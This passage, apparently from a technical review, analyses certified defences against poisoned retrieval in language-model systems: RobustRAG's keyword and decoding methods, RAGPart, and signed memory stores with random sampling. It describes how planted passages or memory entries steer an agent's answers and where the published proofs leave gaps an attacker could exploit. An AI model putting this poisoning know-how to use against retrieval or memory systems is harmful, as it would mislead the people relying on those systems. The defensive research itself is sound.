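For web search, Xiang and colleagues argue that b is typically small because the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to compromise all of the top results. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that getting a page into the top results is hard, and that higher positions are harder still, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting people who manipulate rankings. Their defence also uses the ranking to decide which documents to prefer. Their attacker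 can replace any b of the k documents, and their main theorem assumes b ≤ k/5, which allows two replaced documents out of ten.

This argument about effort is reasonable, but it doesn't produce a number. Xiang and colleagues themselves don't use rank as evidence, because attackers can manipulate it. This is consistent with the argument, since an attacker might be able to push one page to the top without being able to fill half the list. But the defence then relies on the search engine's choice of ten pages while treating their order as unreliable. Copying is also a concern, because if three honest sites repeat a false claim from one planted page, the attacker's text may take up four of the ten places.

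The argument is much weaker when the system doesn't retrieve text through a search company. Some AI agents (systems in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps) keep a store of notes from past conversations and retrieve from it as they would from any database. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites an attack called MemoryGraft in which 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 (9%) made up 48% of what the agent retrieved. If the agent retrieved ten entries at a time, b would be about five, which is too many for any vote to withstand.

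### Partitioning documents inside the retriever

Another approach reduces b before the passages reach the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attacker who adds text to an unrelated document so that the retriever rates the document as similar to the question. Their defence, RAGPart, cuts each document in the database into N fragments and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings within each combination of s fragments. Each combination produces its own list of top documents, and the system keeps the documents that appear on the most lists.

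The method works because a retriever tends to embed a fragment close to the whole document. Contriever, one of the four retrievers tested, is trained to match a random piece of a document to the whole. An honest document should therefore score well in most combinations, whereas the added text appears in only some fragments.

Write C(N, s) for the number of ways to choose s fragments from N. Suppose there is one poisoned document and it gets onto x of the C(N, s) lists. In the worst case it always takes the place of the same honest document, which is left on C(N, s) − x lists. The honest document wins if

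x < ½ C(N, s).

If p of the fragments contain added text and a single one is enough to spoil a combination, then x = C(N, s) − C(N − p, s). With five fragments, combinations of three and two poisoned fragments, that is 10 − 1 = 9 out of 10, and the defence fails. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume instead that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment until it is harmless, so that only combinations with two or more count:

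x = C(N, s) − C(N − p, s) − p · C(N − p, s − 1).

Now x = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is below 5, so the condition holds. With three poisoned fragments, x rises to 7 and the condition fails again. It would hold if there were seven fragments in total, taken in combinations of three.

The argument here depends mainly on the unproven assumption that one poisoned fragment is harmless. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a fragment with an unusually large embedding, which a system could detect. The condition also does not limit p, and someone who writes the whole document can put the question's wording into every fragment.

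The method also loses the guarantee that partitioning gives a classifier, because a retriever returns several documents. A document that ranks tenth on most lists can still appear often enough to be included, whereas a label that comes second in every partition never wins a classifier's single decision. Retrieving only one document would restore the guarantee, but Pathmanathan and colleagues say it would make the system much less useful.

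In experiments on Natural Questions and a set of financial questions, RAGPart reduced the success of all four attacks tested. But the RAGPart paper acknowledges that the method can't stop an on-topic but false document, such as one saying that the capital of France is Berlin. A retriever's embedding shows what a text is about, and that document is about the capital of France. The same problem applies to "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain." RAGPart may make some attacks harder, but it can't supply the b that the later proofs need.

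### Signing entries and sampling them at random

In Sharma's defense of the memory store, a trusted server signs each new entry with a code computed from the entry's content, session and time using a secret key. At retrieval, the system ignores any entry without a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the database can add entries but has only about a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of guessing a valid signature. In tests on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, signing cut the success rate of attacks that used unsigned entries from 93–100% to zero.

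An ordinary user can plant false entries without breaking in, because the agent saves and signs notes from its conversations, including notes of false statements. The signature shows only which system wrote an entry, not whether the entry is true. When Sharma attacked a live agent only by talking to it, the agent's signed note reached the retrieval pool in every trial. The attacker may not need an account. *Hidden in Memory* describes documents and web pages that cause an assistant to store a false memory about its user.

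The second step defends against signed poison. The system retrieves a pool of 20 entries, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judging model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns the first answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries in the pool is planted, a draw of five entries has a 25% chance of containing it. Sharma's bound on the chance of a malicious answer is the probability that at least three of the five draws contain the planted entry, which is 10.4%. The measured rate of malicious answers over 450 trials was 8.0%. The bound rises to 40.2% with two planted entries and 68.4% with three. Keeping it near 10% requires a pool of roughly 19 entries for each planted one.

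Random draws are a strange choice here. Sharma's objection to RobustRAG's fixed groups is that a persistent attacker can get an entry into every group. But compare the two with the same pool and the same number of runs, if a malicious answer needs at least three of the five:

| Planted entries in a pool of 20 | Five random draws of five | Five fixed groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 10.4% | 0% |
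| 2 | at most 40.2% | 0% |
| 3 | at most 68.4% | up to 100% |

Fixed groups are better than random draws for one or two planted entries. Random draws are better for three, but the bound is then too weak to be of much use.

The proof of the bound also assumes that a malicious label needs a majority, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. With seven runs, three malicious answers beat two correct ones and two that are neither. Sharma quotes a bound of 7.1% for seven runs, but if three planted draws are enough, the figure is about 24%. With five runs, two malicious answers can tie for first place, and if the tie goes to the attacker, the bound rises from 10.4% to about 37%. Returning nothing unless one label has a majority would fix this.

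The other gap is that the judge might label an attacker's false answer "correct" along with the honest ones. The system then returns the first of the five answers, and 25% of the time that answer comes from a draw containing the planted entry. Sharma accepts that an attacker might fool the judge but thinks it would be much harder than fooling the agent. I'm less sure, because these questions concern internal company rules, and a judge given only the question and the answer has nothing to check a false spending limit against.

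### Can a filter work without provenance?

Sharma also claims to prove that signing, or some other record of where entries came from, is necessary. The theorem states that if a fixed filter judges each entry only by its content and the question, an attacker can always find a harmful entry that the filter accepts, provided that fluent text exists close to any question in the embedding space.

The claim is false as stated. A filter that rejects everything accepts no harmful entries, and neither does one that accepts only the exact text of 20 approved policies, which would also be useful. The proof constructs a fluent, on-topic entry and shows that it would pass any similarity threshold, but assumes without argument that it would pass every other filter too.

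However, a filter that sees only a sentence cannot let through every genuine update and also block a planted one with the same wording. "The spending limit is now $50,000" could be either, and the filter must treat both cases alike. For the same reason, no system can answer when false sources match the true ones. Sharma's experiment is consistent with this narrower claim. A filter that combined banned keywords with two statistical checks failed on all 15 questions when the planted text read like ordinary company policy.

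Even the narrower claim covers only filters that judge entries one at a time. It doesn't apply to voting, and Sharma says the random draws are exempt because their proof relies on a limit on the number of planted entries. That proof uses the signatures only to define the pool, and RobustRAG's certificates don't use provenance at all. So it doesn't follow that a certified defence must record provenance. There must still be some reason to believe that b is small, which a signature alone doesn't provide.

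Sharma names three ordinary measures that might limit how many partial answers an attacker can control: caps on how much each user can write, rejection of near-duplicates, and logs that let an operator find and remove planted entries afterwards. A daily cap slows the attacker down, but the store is permanent, so an attacker who adds one entry a day has thirty after a month. Rejecting near-duplicates is itself a filter on content, and an attacker can reword entries to get past it. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) also considers attackers who control several accounts, an outside data feed or an internal system that writes to the store, and a per-user cap does little against them.

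Signatures could be more useful for counting entries than for filtering them. If each signature also recorded which account wrote the entry, the system could admit at most one entry per account to the pool. Then b could not exceed the number of accounts the attacker controls, however many entries they wrote. But an honest employee with five useful notes on a subject would also get only one of them in.

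## Combining answers by counting keywords

RobustRAG runs the model on each passage separately, producing up to ten partial answers that may all be worded differently. Its keyword method counts the words these answers share, such as "Everest", instead of counting matching answers. The model then writes a new answer from the words that appear often enough.

### From partial answers to a list of words

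The system first discards every reply that contains "I don't know". Write n for the number of replies left, assuming one passage per group.

The language-processing library spaCy then labels each word in these replies with its part of speech. The system keeps nouns, names, numbers, symbols, adjectives, adverbs and anything spaCy can't classify. It drops everything else, including verbs, articles and prepositions. It reduces each remaining word to its dictionary form, so that "frogs" and "frog" count as the same keyword. It also keeps unbroken runs of these words as phrases. From "Everest is the highest mountain", it extracts the words "Everest", "high" and "mountain" and the phrase "highest mountain".

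Each keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it, so one corrupted answer can raise a keyword's count by at most one. Without this rule, a corrupted answer that read "Fuji Fuji Fuji Fuji" would add as much to the count for "Fuji" as four uncorrupted answers that each mention it once.

A keyword survives if its count is at least

μ = min(αn, β),

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1 and β is a whole number. The default settings that Xiang and colleagues use for short answers are α = 0.2 and β = 3, so a keyword must appear in a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. The threshold depends on n because many passages may be off-topic. If only two replies were left, a fixed threshold of three would delete every word. With these settings β has no effect until there are more than 15 answers, so for a system that retrieves ten passages only α matters.

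Finally, the system sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question, but without the passages or partial answers. The prompt describes the keywords as suggestions "provided by experts". Sorting helps the proof because, if the keywords were in order of first appearance, an attacker could change the prompt by shuffling them. With alphabetical order and greedy decoding, the same set of keywords always produces the same answer.

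Xiang and colleagues give an example with five passages and α = 0.3. The question asks for the species whose females fake their own deaths to avoid unwanted males. The partial answers are "European common frogs", "Some frogs", "Dragonflies", "Female frogs" and "Female frogs", and the threshold is 1.5. "Frog" has four mentions and "female" has two, so both are kept, along with the phrase "female frog". "Dragonfly" has one and is discarded. The final answer is "Female frogs". In a vote on whole answers, "Female frogs" would have led by only 2 to 1.

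The defence fails on their second example, which asks which organisation had recently suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites. One passage leads the model to the correct answer, "NATO". Three others each lead to a different answer, and on the fifth the model abstains. No keyword is counted more than once, so none reaches the threshold of 1.2 and the keyword list is empty. The model then guesses "NASA". An undefended system that read all five passages together answered correctly. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a defence that stops a single planted passage from deciding the answer also stops a single genuine one, but the system could at least have abstained instead of guessing.

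The method also discards the counts after using them. If six answers say "Everest" and two say "K2", both words are kept, but the final prompt doesn't show that "Everest" appeared in three times as many answers. A vote would pick "Everest", whereas here the model has to choose, with little information to guide the choice if the question is about a recent event not covered by its training data.

### The same idea in privacy research

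Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, used nearly the same procedure to protect private data. In their example, a hospital puts clinical records into a model's prompt as worked examples, and a malicious user tries to extract them. They split the records into separate sets, get one answer from each set, and combine the answers so that no single record has much effect on the output. For free text, they count the words across the answers, release the K most frequent under a privacy guarantee, and prompt the model again with those words. They cite as inspiration the bag-of-words method from 1975, which represents a document by its words and ignores their order.

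Privacy and robustness both require that no single input can change the output much. In one of the two ways Wu and colleagues select words, the system can release the top K words without further protection if the Kth most frequent word leads the next one by more than two mentions. This is the voting rule for replaced passages, which requires a margin above 2b, applied to words with b = 1.

Tong Wu and Prateek Mittal co-wrote the paper and later worked on RobustRAG. The RobustRAG paper doesn't cite the earlier work, so it is safer to call that work a precursor than a source. The two methods differ mainly in the cut-off. When K is fixed, a planted word that gets in pushes another one out. With RobustRAG's threshold, whether a word survives depends only on its own count and on n, so a certificate can check each word separately.

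### The certificate

The certification procedure starts with the k − b benign passages that are sure to remain after an injection. It runs the model on each passage, then counts the replies that aren't abstentions (n) and how many of those mention each keyword (c).

The attacker's b passages can produce any number e of further answers, from 0 to b, because a planted passage can also make the model abstain. The threshold is then μ = min(α(n + e), β). A keyword with c benign mentions ends up with at least c and at most c + e, so there are three possibilities:

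- If c ≥ μ, the keyword always stays.
- If c + e < μ, the keyword never gets in.
- If c < μ ≤ c + e, the attacker decides.

For every e, the procedure takes each subset of the words the attacker can switch on or off, adds the words that always stay, runs the final model on the resulting list, and scores the answer. The lowest score across all e is the certified score τ.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for a question about the highest mountain, with b = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 3. The planted passage replaces one of them, and one of the remaining nine is off-topic, which leaves eight benign answers. Six mention Everest, one mentions Nepal, and none mentions Fuji. If the planted passage also produces an answer, there are nine answers and the threshold is 1.8.

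| Keyword | Benign mentions | Mentions after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 6 | 6 or 7 | Always stays |
| Nepal | 1 | 1 or 2 | The attacker decides |
| Fuji | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never gets in |

If we ignore any other words in the answers, the final model can receive only two lists, "Everest" and "Everest, Nepal". If the planted passage makes the model abstain, the threshold is 1.6 and the list is "Everest", so abstaining doesn't add a third list. The researcher runs the model on both lists. Whatever the attacker writes in the planted passage, the final model will give one of these two answers, so the certified score is 1 if both are correct.

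An attacker who only adds passages can't lower a keyword's benign count, but can sometimes remove the keyword by raising the threshold. With five benign answers, a keyword that appears in only one of them meets the threshold of 1.0 if the planted passage leads to an abstention. If the passage leads to an answer instead, the threshold rises to 1.2, and the keyword is dropped unless that answer repeats it. The proof covers this case because, when e = 1, it places such a keyword in the group whose inclusion the attacker decides.

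Real answers produce more switchable words than this. In the frog example with b = 1, the last "Female frogs" passage drops out, "frog" keeps three mentions and always stays, and the ten other keywords and phrases have one mention each. The threshold is 1.5, so the attacker can switch on any of the ten with a single answer, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets to try. Some of the resulting lists include "dragonfly, frog", and the certificate requires the model to choose the frog every time, even though the lists don't show that "frog" had three times as many mentions.

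Some of those 1,024 lists are impossible. For example, any answer that contains the phrase "European common frog" also contains the word "European", so no attack can produce a list that has the phrase but not the word. Testing impossible lists keeps the proof valid but can lower the certified score. Skipping them would certify at least as many questions.

The number of lists doubles with every switchable word, reaching 32,768 at 15 words. If there are more than 15, the procedure stops and returns a certified score of 0, which again can only make the score too low. The deployed system never tries the subsets and needs eleven model calls for ten passages.

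If an attacker can replace passages, the same analysis must cover every set of b passages the attacker could remove. A keyword mentioned twice in the clean answers can then lose one mention before the attacker adds anything, so more words are switchable.

The method works with any model that returns text, including commercial ones that don't reveal their token probabilities. However, the certificate needs deterministic decoding, which GPT-3.5 doesn't support, so Xiang and colleagues averaged that model's results over five runs. Those averages are useful estimates, but they don't prove that the model's answers are robust.

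### When a new word can get in

Now suppose that five of the nine remaining passages are off-topic, leaving only four benign answers. All four mention Everest, and one also mentions Nepal. With a corrupted answer added, the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. A single mention is now enough, so Everest and Nepal always stay, and the attacker can add "Fuji" or any other word. The attacker could also add a phrase such as "sole correct answer Fuji", which the final prompt would present as an expert's suggestion.

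The certification procedure, as printed, doesn't check for this. By the proof's definition, the words that the attacker can switch now include every word in the language with no benign mentions. But the procedure builds its groups from a counter that holds only the words it has seen. All of those have at least one mention, so they all go into the group that always stays, and the group of switchable words is empty. The procedure therefore never tests a list containing "Fuji". It tests only the list "Everest, Nepal", gets a correct answer, and returns a certified score of 1.

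The extreme case is a question for which every benign passage is off-topic. The counter is then empty, so the procedure tests only the model's answer without keywords. If that answer is correct, the question receives a certified score of 1. In a real attack, the planted passage would supply the only partial answer, so its keywords would be the only ones in the final prompt.

Xiang and colleagues state their theorem without any condition on the threshold. It needs one. A word with no benign mentions can reach a count of b, so the proof holds only if

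min(α(n + b), β) > b.

Equality isn't enough, because a word whose count equals the threshold stays. Smaller numbers of corrupted answers don't need separate checks, because the attacker has the best chance of getting a new word in by using the whole budget. Each extra corrupted answer gives the new word one more mention but raises the threshold by at most α.

The condition is easier to understand in two parts. The budget b must be below β, and the corrupted answers must make up less than a fraction α of all the answers that aren't abstentions. With ten passages, the number of benign answers required is as follows, for three pairs of settings that appear in the experiments:

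| α | β | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 of 9 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 8 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 7 |

With the default settings, the proof covers one planted passage only if there are at least five benign answers. It can't cover two planted passages for any question, because even eight benign answers give a threshold of exactly 2. A score from the printed procedure is a proved lower bound only for the questions that meet the condition. For the others, the true worst case may be lower, but not necessarily, since a model given "Everest, Fuji" may well still answer Everest.

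The problem has two simple repairs. The certification procedure could return 0 whenever the condition fails, which would leave the deployed system unchanged but certify fewer questions. Or the deployed system could require every keyword to have more than b mentions, in addition to meeting the usual threshold. With b = 1 and the four benign answers above, Everest has four mentions and stays, Fuji can reach only one and stays out, and the attacker can again decide whether Nepal is included. The second repair seems better because four answers that agree should be able to outweigh one planted passage.

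However, the operator has to choose b in advance, and the system loses any genuine keyword that b or fewer answers mention. In tests on questions about current events, Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds improved certified accuracy but could cut accuracy without an attack from 59% to 52%.

### What a list of keywords leaves out

A set of keywords can fit several contradictory statements. "Everest is higher than K2" and "K2 is higher than Everest" give the same keywords because they differ only in word order. Phrases preserve order only within an unbroken run of kept words.

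Dropping verbs can reverse the meaning of an answer. "The government raised the permit fee" and "The government cut the permit fee" both reduce to "government" and "permit fee". Suppose someone asks what happened to the fee, and it went up according to all ten passages. The final model receives only those two keywords, which it could have predicted from the question.

The method also mostly ignores negation. The word "not" is a particle, which the method discards, so "Everest, not Fuji" counts as a mention of Fuji. This could help an attacker if a false claim about Mount Fuji is popular enough for honest websites to refute it and one of the eight benign answers repeats the refutation. Fuji then has one benign mention, and one planted passage can bring it to two, which is above the threshold of 1.8. If two benign answers refute the claim, Fuji is on the list without any attack.

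The certificate takes these losses into account because it scores the answers that the model writes from each keyword list. If the keywords don't show whether the fee rose or fell, the model will probably answer incorrectly for some lists, and the certified score will be 0. The certificate can miss these errors if the evaluator accepts wrong answers, as a string match does with "Not Everest but Mount Fuji". An attacker can't insert this sentence directly, since the final model receives only keywords, but the model might write it on its own if the keywords include both names. The number of possible answers is finite, so a researcher could check for such sentences by reading them all, at least when there are only a few.

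Counting keywords also doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. "Mount Everest" and "Everest" count as agreeing because they share a word, but "Sagarmatha" is counted separately. If half of the answers use each name, both names will probably pass the threshold, and little is lost. The problem is worse with numbers. "8,849 metres", "8,848 metres" and "29,032 feet" are nearly identical answers to a question about the height of Everest, but each number is counted separately, so all three may fall below the threshold.

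Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that keywords lose information when answers are long. A biography also contains so many keywords that certification becomes infeasible. They therefore tell the model to extract a few short phrases from each passage instead of writing a full answer, and they keep only phrases of more than two words. In a biography of the climber Edmund Hillary, "New Zealand mountaineer" could survive, but "Mount Everest" and "1953" would be too short. A phrase counts twice only if two passages produce it. The final model then writes the biography around the remaining phrases and fills the gaps with what it learned in training. Even with these restrictions, certifying 50 biographies could take 10 to 24 hours.

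Wu and colleagues report that in their private version of the task, summaries lost only about 1% in average ROUGE score under a strict privacy setting. But ROUGE only measures word overlap, so a summary that says the fee was cut instead of raised can still score well. They also tried a method that keeps whole sentences. It averages the embeddings of the partial answers, adds noise, and has the model write several candidate answers without seeing any private examples. It then returns the candidate closest to the noisy average. This preserves verbs and negations, but because the model writes the candidates without the private examples, the right answer to a question about last week's news might not be among them.

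## Combining predictions one token at a time

RobustRAG's decoding method builds one shared answer, combining the model's predictions from each group of passages every time it adds a token. This avoids the main problem with voting on whole answers, which is that long answers rarely match word for word. If one group would have led the model to write "Everest is the highest" but the system chooses "Mount", the model has to continue from "Mount" and will presumably predict "Everest" next for that group. A disagreement over wording therefore affects the combined prediction at only one token.

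The method also keeps the verbs, word order and negations that keyword counting throws away.

### The decoding rule

The system first drops any group from which the model is almost certain to abstain. For each group it computes the probability of the reply "I don't know", and it leaves the group out if that probability is at least γ, which Xiang and colleagues set to 0.99. Then it builds the answer, starting from nothing:

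1. For each remaining group, the model receives the question, the group's passages and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The system adds up these probabilities for each token. With nine groups, a token's total lies between 0 and 9.
3. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the system appends the top token.
4. Otherwise it runs the model on the question and the answer so far, without any passages, and appends the most probable token from that run. Call this the no-passage token.

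The loop ends when the system picks the end token or reaches a length limit.

Suppose three groups give "Everest" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and give "Fuji" 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 1.8 and 1.05, so the margin is 0.75. With η = 0, the next token is "Everest". With η = 1, the margin is below η, so the model answers from memory.

Falling back on the model's memory makes more sense in a long text than in a short one. In a biography of Edmund Hillary, a model that has just written "New" can predict "Zealand" without a retrieved passage. A planted passage can't affect a token predicted this way, as long as the text before it is the same. Xiang and colleagues therefore use η = 1 or η = 4 for biographies and η = 0 for short answers, where there is little earlier text to continue from.

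The filter keeps a group even if the model would abstain on it 95% of the time, and such a group gives a probability of at least 0.95 to "I", the first token of "I don't know". If five off-topic groups do this while four good ones each give "Everest" 0.9, the totals are at least 4.75 for "I" and 3.6 for "Everest", so with η = 0 the answer begins with "I". Keyword counting would have excluded the five abstentions.

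Adding probabilities also differs from counting votes. If nine honest groups each give "Mount" 0.6 and "Everest" 0.4, "Mount" wins a vote by 9 to 0, but its margin in summed probability is only 1.8. A planted passage can push its own group's probability for one token close to 1, so the attacker gets nearly full weight and the honest groups don't. The reverse can happen too. If five groups are almost sure of one token and four slightly prefer another, the vote is a narrow 5 to 4 and the summed margin is large. (Ghitu and Wicker count whole votes for each token, among models trained on separate data.)

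### How far an attacker can move a margin

Write S(t) for the total that token t gets from the benign groups that are sure to remain after the attack. At most b corrupted groups join them, and each adds a probability between 0 and 1. The new total is therefore S(t) + x(t), where x(t) is between 0 and b. For any two tokens s and t, the lead of s over t after the attack is

S(s) − S(t) + x(s) − x(t).

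Since x(s) − x(t) is between −b and b, the attacker can change any token's lead over any other by at most b. This bound still holds if the filter drops a planted passage, because the passage then adds zero. The keyword certificate needs a separate calculation for each number of planted passages that make the model abstain, because its threshold depends on the number of answers. Here η is fixed, so one calculation is enough.

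The rest follows from comparing leads with η. Let A be the highest benign total and B the second highest.

If A − B > η + b, the top token still leads by more than η after the attack, so the system always picks it.

Another token can win only if it leads the top token by more than η. It starts at least A − B behind and gains at most b, so it cannot win if A − B ≥ b − η.

If A − B ≤ η − b, the top token's lead can reach at most (A − B) + b, which is no more than η, and the other tokens can only reach smaller leads. No token can therefore have a lead above η, so the system always uses the no-passage token.

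That leaves the margins in between, for which the attacker may be able to choose between the top token and the no-passage token but can't bring in anything else. Xiang and colleagues arrange these results into four cases:

| Benign margin A − B | Next token |
|---|---|
| Above η + b | The top token |
| Above \|η − b\| and at most η + b | The top token or the no-passage token |
| Above 0 and at most η − b | The no-passage token |
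| Anything else | The proof stops and the certified score is 0 |

With b = 1 and η = 4, the dividing lines are at margins of 5 and 3:

| Margin before the attack | Top token's lead after it | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 4.1 to 6.1 | The top token |
| 4.2 | 3.2 to 5.2 | Either |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | The no-passage token |
| 0 (an exact tie) | −1 to 1 | The proof stops |

In the last row, the procedure stops when it has no reason to. After a tie, no token can lead by more than 1, well below the threshold of 4, so the system is certain to use the no-passage token. Xiang and colleagues assume in their proof that the top token always leads by more than zero, so the printed procedure leaves out ties and returns 0. They say in their appendix that this failure can never happen once η is at least b. Their arithmetic is right, but the printed procedure still fails on a tie. Changing "above 0" to "at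 least 0" in the third case would make the procedure match the appendix.

Exact ties between nonzero totals should be rare, but if the filter drops every benign group, all the totals are zero and every token is a tie. With η ≥ b, the system would then write the whole answer from memory whatever the attacker planted, and the corrected procedure could certify that answer. This mistake is much less serious than the one in the keyword certificate, because it can only make a certified score too low.

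### The tree of possible answers

A guarantee about one token does not cover the whole answer. Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are fixed, so an attacker who changes the fourth token changes the input for all the later ones. The certification procedure therefore follows every text the attacker could cause. When a margin allows two tokens, it continues from both.

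This example uses the Hillary biography with b = 1, η = 4, whole words as tokens and made-up margins. Each word in "Hillary was a New Zealand" has a margin above 5, so there is one path so far. The margin for the next word is only 4.2, so the path splits between "beekeeper", which the passages favour (Hillary did keep bees), and "mountaineer", which the model would write without passages.

On the "beekeeper" side, "and" and "mountaineer" follow with margins of 5.1 and 6, and the sentence ends there. On the "mountaineer" side, the passages favour "and" by 3.5, while the no-passage token is a full stop, so the path splits again. After "mountaineer and" the margin is 2, and the model fills in "explorer" from memory. There are three possible answers:

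- Hillary was a New Zealand beekeeper and mountaineer.
- Hillary was a New Zealand mountaineer.
- Hillary was a New Zealand mountaineer and explorer.

The researcher scores all three, and the lowest score is the certified score τ. An attacker who plants one passage can influence which of the three appears but can't insert a word of their own into any of them, because every word is either the top prediction based on the benign passages or the model's prediction without any passages.

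Combining the two sources can still produce an answer that contradicts the passages, even without an attacker. Suppose the question is whether the government raised the permit fee, and all the passages say that it cut the fee. The answer so far is "The fee was not". Some passages lead to "raised" next and others to "increased", so the margin is small and the system takes the no-passage token. Without the passages, the model doesn't know what happened to the fee and may well write "cut". The result, "The fee was not cut", contradicts every passage. The certificate does catch this error because it scores the finished sentence, but the method is weak here because synonyms tend to split the total at exactly the words that carry the information.

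### Zero threshold or a high one

With η = 0, the two middle cases in the table cannot occur. If the margin exceeds b at every token, the proof gives exactly one answer; otherwise, the certified score is 0. Long answers are more likely to fail than short ones because they have more tokens where the margin can fall short. If each token had an independent 2% chance of failing, only 13% of 100-token biographies would pass at every token.

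Some of these failures are unnecessary. Suppose the first token of the mountain answer has totals of 4.5 for "Mount", 4.2 for "Everest" and 0.1 for "Fuji". The margin is 0.3, so with b = 1 the procedure fails. Only "Everest" can overtake "Mount", because "Fuji" can reach only 1.1 and the total for "Mount" can't fall below 4.5. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, explain that with a small margin the next token can be any malicious token the attacker introduces. The procedure could continue by following "Mount" and "Everest" as separate branches, plus the no-passage token in case the attacker produces an exact tie.

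In general, a token other than the top one can win only if its benign total is above A + η − b. Few tokens qualify when A is well above b, because the benign totals add up to no more than the number of benign groups. The proof has to stop only if A is so low that the attacker could lift thousands of tokens past it. Adding these branches would require no change to the deployed system and should certify more questions at η = 0, but the proof would have to follow a tree instead of a single path.

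With η ≥ b the proof fails only on ties, or never after the correction above. The price is again the size of the tree. Each split can double the number of answers, so 10 splits along every path give 1,024 answers and 20 give more than a million. It helps that the top token and the no-passage token are often the same, as with "Zealand" after "New", in which case there is nothing to split. (The printed procedure would follow both copies anyway, but it's easy to merge them.)

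A threshold between 0 and b has both problems. With b = 2 and η = 1, a margin of 1 or less ends the proof, and a margin above 1 and up to 3 splits the path.

### Scoring a sample of the tree

Xiang and colleagues found that the set of possible answers sometimes grew beyond 1,000. They score biographies with a judging model, which takes money and computing time for every answer, so in some experiments they drew 100 of the possible answers at random, scored those, and reported the lowest score. They mark the affected results, which are the biography scores for η = 1. The results for η = 4 come from complete trees.

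The lower threshold gave the bigger trees because, with b = 1 and η = 1, every margin from just above 0 up to 2 splits the path, and the path never settles on the no-passage token at a positive margin. With η = 4, the path settles on that token at all margins up to 3 and splits only at margins between 3 and 5.

The lowest of 100 sampled scores can't be lower than the lowest of all the scores, and it may be much higher. If 5 of 10,000 possible answers are bad, a random sample of 100 misses all of them 95% of the time. If 1% are bad, it still misses all of them 37% of the time. Any error makes the system look safer than the full calculation would, and a certificate shouldn't overstate safety.

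A statistical guarantee based on sampled answers is not enough against an attacker who knows the system. If all 100 sampled answers are good, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the possible answers are bad. But the attacker will look for the worst answer instead of picking one at random, and the tree contains the path to it.

The sampled score could be above or below the true worst case. The full tree assumes that the attacker can steer every split at will, but a single planted passage probably can't produce the right probabilities at 20 places. The full minimum may therefore be lower than anything a real attack achieves, and the sampled score may be too. Because the sampled score is an estimate, it belongs in a separate column from the proved scores.

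The keyword certificate has the same problem with large sets and handles it more strictly, returning 0 when there are too many lists to try. The decoding certificate could do the same. Another option is to use an evaluator that needs less compute, where one exists. String matching, for example, can score a million short answers with almost no compute.

### What a high threshold takes away

As η rises, more of the text comes from the model's memory. When η equals the number of groups, no margin can exceed the threshold, so the system ignores its passages completely and is perfectly robust to planted ones.

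The loss begins well before that. With η = 4, suppose four of the ten retrieved passages contain the answer and the filter drops the rest. Even if the predictions from all four agree with complete certainty, the margin is 4, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the system uses none of them.

Retrieval matters only at tokens where the passages support a different choice from the one the model would make without them. Suppose someone broke a record last week, and the passages name the new holder, but the model would name the old one without them. If the new name's margin is 5.1, it is safe. At 4.2, an attacker may be able to suppress it, so that the system gives the old name. At 2, the system gives the old name even without an attack. An attacker can't make the system give an invented name, but can sometimes cancel the effect of retrieval, which is enough to make the answer to a question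 about recent events wrong.

A higher threshold therefore doesn't automatically raise certified scores. With η = 0 and b = 1, the new name would be safe at all three of these margins, because each is above 1. With η = 4, it is safe only at 5.1. If the margin were 0.5, the proof would fail with η = 0 and succeed with η = 4. But the successful proof would show that the system gives the old name, so the certified score would be 0 either way. Xiang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. A higher η sometimes improved certified accuracy for larger budgets on Natural Questions, but not on questions about current events. They attributed the difference to the fact that the model could already answer more of the Natural Questions questions on its own. On both sets, a higher η lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

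*EcoSafeRAG* (2025) objects to defences that rely on a model's built-in knowledge, since retrieval is meant to correct and extend that knowledge. It directs this objection at the keyword version of RobustRAG and at part of another defence, and it uses the decoding version as a baseline partly because that version is supposed to avoid the problem. That is fair for η = 0, where built-in knowledge is used only when there is a tie. With η = 4, the objection applies more directly to decoding than to keywords, because the system copies tokens straight from a run of the model that received no passages.

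### Access and cost

The decoding method needs the next-token probabilities for every group at every step, and it must be able to make the model continue from text it might not have produced from that group alone. Anyone running an open model can do this, but commercial services often make it awkward or impossible. Xiang and colleagues left GPT-3.5 out of their decoding experiments because each call returned the probabilities for only one next token. A 100-token answer from ten groups would have taken about 1,000 calls, each processing its passage from the beginning, compared with eleven calls for keyword counting.

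The comparison is reversed on one's own hardware. An open model can store and reuse its computations for earlier tokens. Each of the ten runs also handles only one passage, so together they take much less computation than ten ordinary runs. With Mistral-7B on a single A100 graphics processor, a biography took 7.7 seconds without a defence, 9.6 seconds with decoding and 14.9 seconds with keywords. These times do not include certifying the answer.

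### Later methods that work on probabilities

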